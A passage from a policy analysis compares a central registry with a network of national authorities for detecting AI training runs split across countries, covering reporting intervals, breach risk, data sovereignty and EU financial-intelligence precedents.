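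In the four-country example, Country A's authority might learn the total and then need permission from B, C and D to show their figures to international inspectors. Getting permission could take as long as getting the figures did. The agreement could avoid this delay by giving permission in advance for any customer whose total passes the alert level. A central registry would need the same rule if countries kept control over the reports they filed, as they do in Interpol's databases.

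### How long training runs last

The 87 days in the four-country example are realistic. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Large training runs have grown about 40% longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's estimate from 38 language models that were among the largest of their time. Epoch AI expects this growth to reach a limit around 2027, because a run of more than about nine months (with a 90% range of about 6 to 14 months) would not make economic sense. Rahman's limit of four and a half months is lower partly because Rahman also accounts for growing budgets. Epoch AI leaves them out because it believes developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

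A developer with enough chips can also finish much sooner. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. If the developer in the example used 200,000 chips instead of 40,000, it would take about 17 days to perform its 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Reports twice a year

Suppose providers report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald propose. The run in the four-country example starts on January 1, the first reporting period ends on June 30, and filing and checking take two weeks. Five working days count as seven calendar days.

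- **March 14:** The developer's total passes the treaty threshold.
- **March 28:** The run ends.
- **June 30:** The reporting period ends.
- **July 14:** The reports are ready. A central registry finds the total in less than a second.
- **July 21:** A network finds the total if the authorities reply within five working days.
- **August 13:** A network finds the total if the replies take a month.

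The registry gives an answer a week sooner than the network with five-day replies, but the run ended 108 days before the reports were ready. An answer from either design could still lead to a fine or to restrictions on the finished model, and a week's delay would make little difference to those measures.

Only about one start date in five would let the reports arrive in time. For example, a run that began in early May would still be going in mid-July, and the reports would show compute use above half the treaty threshold. But a developer that knew the reporting dates could avoid those start dates.

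Longer runs would be easier to catch. If the same run took nine months, the reports for January to June would show 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exceeds the alert level of 7.5 × 10²⁵, which allows for errors in utilization. The registry would raise an alert on July 14, about a month before the total passed the threshold.

### Weekly reports

Now suppose providers report each customer's running total every week. They have two days to file, and automatic checks take another day, so the reports for the period up to February 25 are ready on February 28. They show a combined 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for an alert.

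In the network, each authority checks its customers against the other authorities' filters every week and requests the amounts whenever it finds a match. The table shows when someone would learn that the total had passed the alert level.

| Arrangement | Date of the answer | Compared with March 14, when the total passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Central registry, providers file directly | February 28 | 14 days before |
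| Network, replies in one working day | March 1 | 13 days before |
| Network, replies in five working days | March 7 | 7 days before |
| Network, replies in ten working days | March 14 | The same day |
| Central registry, national authorities take 15 working days to forward reports | March 21 | 7 days after |
| Network, replies in one month | March 30 | 16 days after, and 2 days after the run ends |

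In this case, the reply time determines whether anyone can intervene in time. Under the deadlines in Scher and colleagues' agreement, inspectors could arrive no sooner than about a week after an alert. They would arrive about a week before the total passed the threshold if providers filed directly with the registry, but at about the time it passed if replies took five days.

A central registry can be slower than a national network. If national authorities forwarded reports as slowly as the EU allows its customs offices to forward cash declarations, the registry would find the total two weeks later than a network whose members reply in five days.

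Members of a network could gain time by asking earlier. The four providers' first reports, totaling 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would all be ready on February 7. If Country A's authority requested the amounts that day, even a reply that took a month would arrive on March 9. The figures would be old and well below the threshold, but the authority could work out from the customer's rate of use that the customer was about to exceed it.

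Weekly reports would be too slow for the 17-day run with 200,000 chips. Its total would pass the threshold on day 15, but the central registry would not raise an alert until day 17, the day before the run ended. A network with five-day replies would find the total on day 24. To intervene in time, authorities would need daily reports or a duty on the developer to declare the run before it started. A duty to declare would not help against a developer willing to break the rules.

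The longest part of the delay therefore depends on both the design and the reporting interval.

| Design | Longest part with reports twice a year | Longest part with weekly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Central registry | Wait for the next report | Wait for the next report, unless national authorities forward reports slowly |
| Central index with totals | Wait for the next report | Wait for the next report, if national authorities update the index promptly |
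| Central index without totals | Wait for the next report | Human reply |
| Network with filters | Wait for the next report | Human reply |
| Network with automatic replies | Wait for the next report | Wait for the next report |

The table leaves out a network that relies on requests alone because its members would have no particular reason to ask about the developer.

### Automatic replies

A network could answer as quickly as a registry if software sent the replies. Country A's authority would enter a customer number, and the computers in B, C and D would return the number of FLOP the customer had used in each country. FIU.net's move to structured fields is a step in this direction, but the 2024 directive's deadlines still allow time for an FIU to handle each request.

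Weekly reports would make automatic replies hard to avoid. If an authority had 100 customers that each produced hits in three other countries, it would have to send 300 requests a week and might receive as many. A small staff could hardly answer that many by hand within five working days, and most would concern customers far below the treaty threshold.

Far fewer cases should need a person's judgement. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These totals cover only publicly announced models, and an agreement that restricted such runs would presumably reduce them. Software could add up each customer's compute, and officials could then deal with the few customers near the threshold.

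A state that allowed automatic replies could not review a request before answering it. Under the 2024 directive, a request between FIUs must give the relevant facts, the reasons for asking, the link with the other country and the intended use. An official can read these and ask questions if something seems wrong. Software could check that the fields were filled in, but it would be poor at judging whether the reasons were true.

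Without that check, another government could ask about every well-known AI developer each week and follow its competitors' training runs almost as they happened. A state might also reveal a military customer because nobody had marked the record as exempt, and it could not take the answer back if an official noticed the mistake a day later.

The members could limit what the software reveals. It could answer only authorities that had a report on the same customer, and it could keep a log so that a state could see afterwards who had asked about its customers and how often. It could also return an amount only if it was above a set minimum, but a minimum that was too high would hide split runs again. In the four-country example, the minimum would have to be below about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because that is all each provider has supplied when the combined total reaches the alert level.

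Another option is to send each reply automatically after 24 hours unless an official objects. With weekly reports, Country A's authority would have the total on March 1, one day later than with a central registry. The other countries could still stop a reply, but they would have to object openly within a day and could no longer delay it by leaving the request unanswered.

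## What a break-in or leak would expose

The faster officials can search compute reports, the more a thief could do with a stolen login. The reports show what AI developers are working on, often before the developers announce it, though they contain no model weights or training code.

### Who would want the reports

We infer the likely thieves and their motives from what the reports would contain. A rival developer that learned the size and timing of a competitor's next model could bring forward its own release. An intelligence service would look for military customers. People trying to steal model weights would want the site and dates, which show where a valuable model is and how long it will probably stay there, though they would still have to break into the data center.

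An international agency might also hold some of the models themselves. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would let the agency ask for finished models and for checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would keep most of these models small by today's standards, but a thief could steal them from the agency without breaking into the data center.

Reports reveal more when combined. In the four-country example, a thief who breaks into Country A's authority learns that the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP there, which could have trained a whole model or part of a larger one. With all four reports, the thief knows the size of the run and which four companies it depends on. With a full registry, the thief could rank the world's large developers and follow their growth. If the agency also kept a list of each data center's chips, the thief could look for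 sites with many chips and few reported customers, which might be doing secret military work.

The number of possible connections between reports grows faster than the number of reports. A set of 100 reports contains 4,950 pairs that might belong together, and a set of 1,000 contains 499,500, about 100 times as many. This is a reason to think the harm from a breach grows roughly with the square of the share of reports lost.

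### A simple breach model

Suppose that every store of reports, whether national or international, has a 2% chance each year of losing everything in it to a thief. The 2% is only an illustration. A central registry would lose 2% of the world's reports in an average year. Twenty equal national stores, each with 5% of the reports, would lose the same:

20 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.02

The difference is in how often breaches occur and how much each one exposes. The registry would have a breach about once in 50 years, and it would expose every report. The chance that at least one of the 20 national stores has a breach in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, but a typical breach would expose only a twentieth of the reports.

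If harm grows with the square of the share lost, and the stores' risks are independent, the expected harm in a year is:

H = p(1 − p) × Σ s(i)² + p²

Here p is the yearly chance of a breach and s(i) is the share of all reports in store i. Losing all the reports counts as a harm of 1. H is 0.02 for the registry and about 0.0014 for 20 equal stores, or one-fourteenth as much.

Equal shares are unrealistic because chips are concentrated in a few countries. Using the March 2025 estimate of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, and splitting the other 10% equally among 18 countries, the network's expected harm rises to about 0.012. The American store accounts for more than nine-tenths of that. Reporting to each provider's home country would probably bring the network even closer to a registry.

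A registry could match this figure by reducing its yearly risk from 2% to 1.2%. One agency might be able to afford better security than 20 authorities could, but it would attract more determined attackers.

Changing the 2% hardly affects the comparison. At 10%, the expected harm is 0.10 for the registry and 0.063 for the network with realistic shares. The comparison depends much more on how harm grows with the share of reports lost. If harm is proportional to that share, the two designs are equal. If a small leak does most of the damage, so that harm grows with the square root of the share, the expected harm from 20 equal stores is about four times that from a registry.

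A spy who only wants to know whether a particular developer is training a large model is in a similar position. In the four-country example, a report from any of the four authorities would be enough to find out. The chance that at least one of them is breached in a given year is about 8%, compared with 2% for a registry.

### Copies, shared software and weak members

The basic calculation assumes that each report exists in one place and that a breach in one country has no effect on the others. The table shows the results without these assumptions. "Estimated shares" means that one country has 75%, another has 15%, and 18 small countries share the rest.

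| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one breach | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| One central registry | 2% | 0.020 |
| Registry, with full copies held by two governments | 6% | 0.059 |
| Registry, with national authorities keeping what they forward (estimated shares) | 35% | 0.032 |
| 20 equal national stores | 33% | 0.0014 |
| 20 national stores, estimated shares | 33% | 0.012 |
| Estimated shares, half of the risk in shared software | 19% | 0.016 |
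| Estimated shares, 10% risk in each small country | 86% | 0.012 |

Extra copies of the reports add most to the risk. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, the United States and China would both receive the agency's data, so a thief could steal all of it from the agency's, American or Chinese copy. A registry that receives its reports through national authorities also adds to the risk unless those authorities delete their copies. In every design, providers keep their own billing records, which thieves can also target.

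For shared software, the figures in the table are based on a 1% yearly chance that one flaw opens every store at once, plus a 1% yearly chance that each store is breached on its own. This makes breaches less frequent but more harmful. If all of the risk came from shared software, the network would be no safer than a registry.

Members with weak security make breaches much more frequent but barely change the expected harm, as long as they hold only their own reports. They matter far more if members routinely share data. Suppose each of the 20 authorities receives a monthly list of every customer's total, which is one way for a network to find split runs. A thief could then get all the totals by breaking into any one authority. The yearly chance of such a theft is 33%, or 86% with weak members, compared with 2% for a central index.

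### Break-ins from outside

The theft from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) shows how much an intruder can take from a single store of records. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, hackers stole background investigation records that included the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Some of the records contained notes from interviews, and about 5.6 million included fingerprints. In a related theft, hackers took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees, most of whom were also among the 21.5 million.

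OPM announced both thefts in 2015. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that investigators traced the intruders back to 2012, and that OPM had kept such poor logs that nobody will ever know everything the intruders took. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that the agency's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from their inspector general. The United States named China as the leading suspect, which China's foreign ministry called "absurd logic", according to The Japan Times (2015). OPM has since paid for identity monitoring and insurance for the people affected.

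International agencies have similar problems. On December 4, 2026, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, disclosed that an attacker had used a flaw in its health information system to reach the personal data of 660,000 people in at least 11 countries. *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach* (Greig, 2026) adds that the attacker got sensitive health information on 140,000 of them. UNHCR does not know who was responsible. The breach model assumes this kind of loss for a central registry, where a single flaw exposes data from many countries.

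A breach can also make companies less willing to report. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 US banks. Fortune (2025) reports that hackers used an administrative account to read the email of senior OCC staff from May 2023 until early 2025. They had access to about 150,000 messages, some containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. S&P Global reports that the OCC learned of the intrusion from Microsoft.

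After the OCC was hacked, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending it information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Large cloud companies might react the same way to a breach of their compute reports. If the American ones stopped filing, a central registry would lose most of its incoming data. A national network would do little better, because the American authority would lose the same reports.

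In February 2026 an outside researcher found a flaw in BankNet, the OCC's portal for banks. The OCC fixed it the next day and said it had found no sign of unauthorised access to confidential bank information. A compute registry would need a similar portal, and providers would want to know that somebody was testing it for flaws.

The December 2024 breach of the US Treasury illustrates the risk of shared software. The hackers got in through BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing access to computers. Law firms, nongovernmental organizations and other government agencies were also victims, according to Fortune (2025). National authorities in a compute network would probably all use the same exchange software, and many might buy security products from the same few companies.

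When Chinese hackers broke into the US Treasury, one of their targets was the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can block Chinese ones. Lyngaas attributes this to three US officials in *Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments*. An authority that investigates foreign AI developers would hold similar information about companies and their owners, and would probably attract the same attackers.

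### Stolen logins and insiders

An intruder with an official's password can search a central database without exploiting a software flaw. FICOBA is a central database of every bank account in France, run by the tax authority, the DGFiP. According to DGFiP's *Accès illégitimes au fichier national des comptes bancaires FICOBA* (2026), an intruder searched it illegally between January 28 and February 13, 2026. The intruder used the login of an official at another government body, who had access because ministries share information. The database's own security was intact, according to the government's reply to the member of parliament Clouet in *Piratage du FICOBA*.

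The intruder saw details of about 1.2 million accounts, including names, addresses and account numbers. American Banker's *1.2 million French bank accounts exposed in breach* notes that the balances were not visible. This was a small part of the database, so the breach model, in which every breach exposes all the stored data, overstates the harm from some incidents. But the tax authority cut off all outside access to FICOBA, and in a reply published on April 28, the government said that access was still closed. By then, officials elsewhere who needed the data for their work had been without it for more than two months.

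A later attack on the same tax authority exposed data on at least 678,437 people and businesses, according to figures from the website French Breaches that another member of parliament quotes (Bigot, in *Vol de données à Bercy*).

The FICOBA case shows the risk of a central registry that national authorities can search directly. If 20 authorities each had ten users, the agency would have to rely on 200 people, most of them outside its control, to protect their logins. In a national network, a stolen login would give direct access to only one country's reports, although the thief could use it to send queries to the others.

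Stronger passwords do not stop insiders, who already have access. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards was a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Edwards saved confidential bank reports and thousands of other sensitive files to a flash drive that FinCEN had provided. Between October 2017 and October 2018, Edwards sent some of the material to a reporter, partly as photographs over an encrypted messaging app.

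Nicodemus puts the number of leaked bank reports at 2,100. They became the basis of the FinCEN Files, a 2020 journalistic investigation into suspicious transfers worth more than $2 trillion, according to OCCRP's *FinCEN Files Whistleblower Handed 6 Month Sentence* (2021). Edwards, who leaked the reports, claimed to be a whistleblower who had tried official channels first, and received a six-month prison sentence. Some of the reports concerned the Russian embassy, which shows that a national store can hold secrets from many countries. The American compute authority would hold foreign secrets too, because many foreign developers rent chips in the United States.

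Insider theft is easier when too many accounts have broad access. In a 2024 audit of the Schengen Information System, a database that European border and police authorities share, the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised an "excessive number" of accounts with administrator-level access. It also found thousands of security problems it rated highly severe, according to Bloomberg's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025).

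The contractor, Sopra Steria, took between eight months and five and a half years to fix problems after hearing about them, according to leaked documents described in Biometric Update's *Sopra Steria under fire for EU border biometric system vulnerabilities*. The European Commission said in July 2025 that there was no evidence of stolen data (Agence Europe's *Security flaws in Schengen Information System* (2025)). The audit is therefore evidence of the risk in a shared central system, but it does not document a breach.

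### When one country loses another's data

The best evidence on weak members comes from tax administration. Under the Common Reporting Standard, tax authorities automatically exchange information on bank accounts held by foreign residents. On July 15, 2019, a hacker gave the media data from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. The leak exposed data on about 4 million living Bulgarians and 1.1 million who had died, according to Tax Notes, although it involved only 3% of the agency's databases.

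The OECD's *Statement on the data breach in the National Revenue Agency of Bulgaria* (2019) confirms that the leak included data from other countries' tax authorities. The data became vulnerable once they were on Bulgaria's own computers, and the system that carries data between countries was not involved. Countries must meet international security standards before they can receive any data, so a compute network that checked its members in the same way could still have a breach like this.

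The Global Forum, the international body that oversees exchanges of account data, suspended them for Bulgaria. Switzerland, for example, withheld the data it was due to send at the end of September (International Adviser's *Switzerland stops information exchange with Bulgaria*). Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the tax agency €2.6 million (Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*).

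In a related exchange of reports on multinational companies, Bulgaria temporarily agreed to send reports without receiving any (Diacron, *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports*, 2020). A compute agreement could copy this rule. If Country B had a breach in the four-country example, it would keep reporting the developer's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the others, so they could still find the full total. If the exchange stopped in both directions, the other three would see only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the treaty threshold. A breached central registry could not stay useful in this way, because providers would have nowhere else to file.

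### Lawful access used for spying

The 2% in the breach model does not apply to a government that uses its right to search the reports to track foreign developers, because such a government does not need to break in. It can misuse its access every day, and its searches may look the same as genuine ones. Such misuse is also less likely than a theft to become public, because it leaves no damage to discover.

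Separate national stores only partly limit what governments can learn about foreign AI developers. They prevent Country A from browsing Country B's reports, but Country A can still read its own compute providers' reports on foreign customers. The United States has the largest share of the chips, so it could lawfully learn a great deal about other countries' AI developers under any of the designs. A central registry that other governments could search would give them the same advantage, which some countries might consider fairer and others more dangerous.

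### Remedies by design

An agreement can reduce the harm from a breach by limiting what is stored, and it can make misuse easier to notice. How much each remedy helps depends on where the reports are kept.

| Remedy | Central registry | Central index with totals | National network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | Large benefit: the agency can leave the site and purpose with national authorities | Mostly achieved already | Smaller benefit: national authorities need full reports for investigations |
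| Short retention | One deletion rule, but copies held elsewhere must go too | As for the registry; full reports need a separate national rule | Every member must delete its own reports and those it has received |
| Query logs | One log for one team to watch | One log for the index, plus national logs for full reports | Separate logs; the host can count messages between members |
| Separating identities from totals | A second body keeps the names | A second body keeps the names | Useful for exchanges; each authority still knows its own providers' customers |

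A registry that held fewer fields would expose less in a leak. To add up a customer's compute, it needs only a customer number, the FLOP and the period. In 2020 the EDPS supported the same principle for a platform to link the EU's national bank-account registers, which was to show only the minimum information required. FICOBA held no balances, which limited what its intruder could learn. If removing the site and purpose reduced the harm from losing a compute registry by 40%, its expected harm would fall to 0.012, the same as for the national network with estimated shares. The registry would then be very close to a central index with totals.

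**Short retention.** People who had a background investigation as far back as 2000 were very likely victims of the 2015 OPM theft. If a compute registry received the maximum of 25,000 reports a year and kept them for 15 years, a thief could take up to 375,000. Deleting reports after 18 months, the longest period over which Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spread a run, would reduce this to 37,500.

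Deletion helps less against an intruder who stays. Someone who stays in the system for 20 months, roughly as long as the OCC's hackers did, can copy each new report as it arrives. With 18-month retention, the intruder would collect 38 months of reports. If the agency deleted each report after one month, the intruder would still get 21 months of them.

**Query logs.** A query log would have helped OPM establish what it had lost. If somebody monitors the log, it can also reveal a theft in progress. The FICOBA intruder looked at an average of about 70,000 accounts a day, far more than an official would need. Compute reports are harder to protect this way because there are so few of them. At one kilobyte each, a full year's reports would total at most 25 megabytes, and a list of the 100 largest customers would fit in a few photographs. An agency would therefore need a low daily limit for each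 user and a second person's approval for bulk downloads.

The logs need protection too, since they show which developers each government is investigating. In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence confirmed a breach of an unclassified system for intelligence from public sources (Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). Even where the information in such a system is public, a record of searches could show a foreign government what analysts were looking for.

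A second body could assign each customer a random number and keep the list of names. The four providers in the example would all report under the same number, so the agency could add their reports to get 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP without knowing who the customer was. It would ask for the name only after the alert. If the two bodies used different staff and software, and each had a 2% yearly risk of a breach, the chance of both being breached in the same year would be 0.04%.

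The numbers that identify customers in the reports should be random. If they were computed from public registration numbers, a thief could run the same computation for every known AI company and look for matches. Random numbers would still protect large customers less than small ones, because a thief could compare the dates and amounts of compute in the stolen reports with the models that companies later release.

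## National control over the data and the right to refuse

Some governments would worry about a central registry even if they trusted the agency to keep it secure, because they might not want the agency itself to have reports on companies in their territory.

### Four objections to a central registry

Governments could have at least four separate objections, and each calls for a different remedy.

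A country that sends its compute reports to a central registry loses legal control over them. While a report stays in Country A, the country's courts can order a correction and its parliament can change who may read it. They would normally have no such power over an international agency. The agreement could let countries restrict or delete their own entries, as Interpol does, but a country could then delete the evidence of a violation.

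A report on a military or intelligence customer, such as a defence contractor, could expose secret work even if everyone at the agency followed the rules. But if the agreement exempted such customers, a government could hide a forbidden run by calling it military. As a compromise, providers could report these customers under code numbers and give only the FLOP used and the period. In a country with few AI developers, though, other governments might easily guess who a very large unnamed customer was.

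A government may also fear that its rivals will run the agency. Whether they do depends much more on who appoints and controls the staff than on where the computers are. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China could invite other countries to discussions and show them the sensitive information they need to take part. But the two governments would choose which countries to invite, and a country they left out would have good reason to keep its reports at home.

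Finally, a national authority may not want to lose the trust of the companies that report to it. Officials who deal with the same few companies every month can ask informal questions, and the companies may volunteer information they aren't required to report. A distant agency would find it harder to build such relationships.

A network deals well with the objections about legal control and companies' trust. It gives less protection against rivals, who may control the host. It also does not fully hide a military customer, because another authority may find a match when it searches for the customer's name.

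### The dispute over a single filing point in 2019

European financial investigators have already argued about several of these points. A bank that operates in several EU countries may have to report to several FIUs. For its 2019 review, the European Commission asked whether companies should instead file all their reports of suspicious transactions with a single contact point. The contact point would pass each report to every country concerned, so FIUs would have to forward fewer reports to each other.

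The companies had mixed views but were open to the idea if the contact point was part of a future EU body supporting the FIUs. The FIUs and regulators opposed it. Besides language barriers and delays, the FIUs raised legal objections. They cited their own independence and subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where its member states cannot do a job well enough themselves. They also saw a possible conflict with the international standard that companies report to the FIU of the country where they are established. Finally, they were concerned about trust, both between FIUs and the companies in their territory and among the FIUs themselves.

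Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because a single contact point would have saved companies paperwork and taken a core task away from the FIUs. The Commission did not say how many companies or FIUs held each view, so it is hard to tell how strong the support was.

The FIUs argued that common templates and an agreed process for forwarding reports would achieve the same results. This alternative has developed slowly. Several FIUs were hardly using FIU.net's forwarding function at the time, and FIUs do not have to fill in AMLA's templates directly in FIU.net until July 2028, nine years after the dispute.

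### The comparison of 2021

Two years later the Commission considered the bigger change of replacing the national FIUs with a single EU unit. Its *Impact Assessment Accompanying the Anti-money laundering package* (2021) scores this option against three others on a scale from −− (strongly negative) to ++ (strongly positive), where 0 means no change.

| Option | Effectiveness | Cost-effectiveness | Coherence | Overall |
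|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIUs keep meeting as an informal expert group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Commission sets binding standards for FIUs | + | ++ | + | + |
| A new EU authority supports and coordinates the FIUs | ++ | + | ++ | ++ |
| A single EU unit replaces the FIUs | − | −− | ++ | − |

The Commission therefore rated a single unit as worse than doing nothing. It chose the support body, which became part of AMLA. It also rejected the option of setting the standards itself, even though that scored best on cost-effectiveness, because it would have had full control over the templates used by FIUs, which are supposed to be independent.

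The Commission accepted that a single unit might solve all the problems that came from having separate national ones. It had several reasons for rejecting the idea anyway:

- **Legal basis:** The change would have needed far-reaching reforms in areas outside the EU treaty article that the Commission was using, which concerns the internal market.
- **National files:** FIUs work much like intelligence services and rely on police, court, customs and tax records. Without access to all of these, an EU unit would have produced poor analysis that was of little or no use to the police.
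- **Cost:** The unit would have needed at least as many staff and as much money as all the national FIUs together. Closing the national FIUs would have added to the cost.
- **Interruption:** There was a serious risk that work would stop during the transfer.
- **Opposition:** Member states strongly opposed a centralised FIU "of any form".

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)421* (2021), which introduces the proposal for AMLA, calls an EU-level FIU disproportionate.

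The scores are judgements rather than measurements. Opposition from member states shows that a single unit was unlikely to win approval, but it is weak evidence of how well the unit would have worked.

The Commission thought centralisation could be effective. In the same document, it considered having one EU body supervise every company covered by the money-laundering rules, of which Sweden alone had more than 20,000. It gave that option a + for effectiveness and a −− for cost-effectiveness. The single FIU probably scored lower for effectiveness because it would have depended on national files.

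### Parliament's case for an EU unit

The European Parliament disagreed. In March 2019 it called on the Commission to consider an EU FIU that would be a hub for joint investigations and have its own powers to investigate cross-border financial crime. The call was part of a long resolution, *Financial crimes, tax evasion and tax avoidance* (2019), which passed by 505 votes to 63, with 87 abstentions. In July 2020 Parliament asked the Commission to consider setting up the planned support body as an EU FIU. That request was in its *Resolution on a comprehensive Union policy on preventing money laundering* (2020), which passed by 534 votes to 25, with 122 abstentions.

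Both resolutions covered many other subjects, so the votes do not show how many members wanted a single EU FIU. But a large majority was at least willing to support a text that included one.

*The proposed Anti-Money Laundering Authority, FIU cooperation, powers and exchanges of information* (Allegrezza, 2022), a study for the European Parliament, gives the arguments for and against an EU financial intelligence unit (FIU). The arguments in favour are that an EU unit would see all suspicious transactions reported in the EU and treat them in the same way. It could also make up for the shortage of trained staff and good software in national FIUs, and negotiate with countries outside the EU on behalf of all members.

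However, national FIUs have informal contacts with police and other local bodies that help them get information quickly. Allegrezza also considers financial intelligence at least as sensitive as military intelligence, and concludes that the EU was not yet ready to take it over. The study's preferred option is the one the EU chose, in which AMLA coordinates the national FIUs.

Allegrezza also describes two compromises. AMLA could host a single contact point that collected all the reports, while national FIUs did the investigating. Or it could collect reports only from the financial institutions it supervises directly.

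A compute agreement could similarly have the few largest cloud companies report to the agency and leave smaller providers to their national authorities. This would work in the four-country example only if enough of the providers were large. If only two were, the agency would see 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the alert level of 7.5 × 10²⁵.

### The same reasons applied to compute reports

Most of the Commission's reasons seem to apply less strongly to compute reports. This is an inference, since no group of governments is known to have made this choice yet.

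The legal basis should be less of a problem than it was for the Commission, which had to work with an existing treaty. The members of an AI agreement would write a new one and could give the agency any powers they agreed on. They would still have to change some national laws, such as those that protect trade secrets.

Police and tax records are also less important because the agency does not need them to add up FLOP, though it might need them to discover that four customers have the same owner. The agency would therefore depend on national authorities in the cases where a developer is trying hardest to hide.

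Cost is a much weaker objection. The agency would receive fewer compute reports a year worldwide than Finland's and Sweden's FIUs together received in 2018, and it would deal with far fewer companies.

Countries have no national systems for compute reports, so a central registry would not interrupt existing work. That would change once they had hired staff, bought software and passed laws for national authorities. Governments that want a central registry would probably find it easiest to create one at the start.

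Routine compute reports require no judgement about what is suspicious, so they depend less on trust between companies and national officials than informal warnings would. A provider might give such a warning if it noticed that a customer was disguising its training.

Government opposition, on the other hand, could be stronger than it was in the EU. Some compute reports would concern armed forces or their contractors and so would amount to military intelligence. EU member states share a court and data protection law, and most belong to the same military alliance, yet they refused to merge their FIUs. Countries that regard each other as military rivals would have even more reason to refuse. This objection alone could rule out a full registry, even if it would be cheap and legally simple to run.

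### How a network protects control

In a network, a country keeps control by deciding what to send, to whom and on what conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on the mechanisms to be put in place by Member States* (2024) sets detailed rules for this.

An FIU may decline to share information only in rare cases, when sharing it could breach a basic principle of its country's law. By July 2028 each member state must tell the Commission what those cases are, and the Commission will publish the list. A year later the Commission must report on whether these exceptions are justified.

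The sender can also restrict how the recipient uses the information, and the recipient needs the sender's consent to pass it on. The sender should give consent promptly and as widely as possible. It can refuse if the new use falls outside the money-laundering rules, could harm an investigation or would conflict with fundamental principles of national law, and it must explain any refusal.

These limits can be costly. The Commission's review cites testimony from a 2019 parliamentary hearing that FIUs had information about Cum-Ex, a tax scandal that cost member states around €55 billion, but could not share it with the tax authorities at the time. The testimony does not show how much money earlier sharing would have saved.

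### An open refusal and a missing record

In the four-country example, suppose all four authorities use filters of customer names, and Country C refuses to give the amount in its report. Country A's authority has its own report of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and learns of the same amount in both B and D, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵. The hit in Country C's filter shows that the developer also passed the reporting floor of 10²⁵ FLOP there. The total must therefore be above the treaty threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Country A's authority can detect the violation without knowing Country C's exact figure.

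Country C could hide much more by leaving the developer out of its filter. Country A's authority would then get no hit from C, and the total would appear to be 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the EU's rules, FIUs likewise match only the data they choose to make available on FIU.net. The directive's strict conditions for refusing a request do little to help other countries obtain records they do not know exist.

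A compute agreement would therefore need rules on what goes into the filter as well as on refusals. It could require every authority to include all customers above the reporting floor, with military customers listed by code number. All providers would have to use the same code for a given military customer, or authorities would fail to match the reports about it. A country could still refuse to reveal the customer's name, the site and the purpose.

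### AMLA's choice of general consent

An agreement also needs a default for cases in which the sender does not say how widely the recipient may share its information. For FIU.net, AMLA chose general consent in 2026 to avoid delays. AMLA's *Draft Implementing Technical Standards* offers three levels of consent:

- **General:** The recipient may pass the information to any competent authority in its own country, including the police. It may also share it with the EU's public prosecutor and anti-fraud office where they are competent, and with foreign FIUs named in the request.
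- **Restricted:** The information stays within the receiving FIU.
- **Specific:** The recipient may pass the information only to authorities that the sender names.

A sender that chooses the restricted option must give its reasons, unless they are confidential. AMLA also considered making restricted consent the default, which would have given personal data the most protection. It rejected that default because the directive already requires FIUs to consent as widely as possible, so most senders would have had to change the setting each time.

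AMLA accepted that its choice provides "a lower level of security by default", but argued that confidential information is still safe because the sender can choose a stricter option and must always state the permitted use. That argument depends on officials noticing when a case is sensitive, and someone answering an urgent request may leave the default in place.

General consent would be riskier for compute reports. Country A's authority could pass a foreign developer's figures to its own armed forces or to the office that controls chip exports, and the country that sent the figures might never find out. Members of an AI agreement would probably have no shared court to complain to. They would also have far fewer cases than FIUs, so asking for consent would take less work. Restricted consent therefore looks like the better default, except for customers above the alert level.

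### Answers that rivals do not believe

All these rules depend on countries answering truthfully. An FIU must use the same powers to answer a foreign request as it would in a domestic case, and AMLA can suspend an FIU's access to FIU.net if that access threatens the security of the information or if the FIU's independence is in doubt. An agreement led by the United States and China would have no comparable authority above the two governments. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement.

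Suppose Country B secretly supports the developer in the four-country example and orders its authority to conceal the report. The other countries in a network would find a total of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as would a central registry that received its reports through national authorities. Both systems would raise an alert because the total exceeds the alert level of 7.5 × 10²⁵, but the developer would appear to be below the treaty threshold. If Country C also concealed its report, the total would be 6 × 10²⁵ and neither system would raise an alert.

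Direct filing would help only if the provider in Country B could disobey its own government, and a provider that depends on that government for licenses and electricity probably could not. A central registry therefore offers little protection against a state willing to lie.

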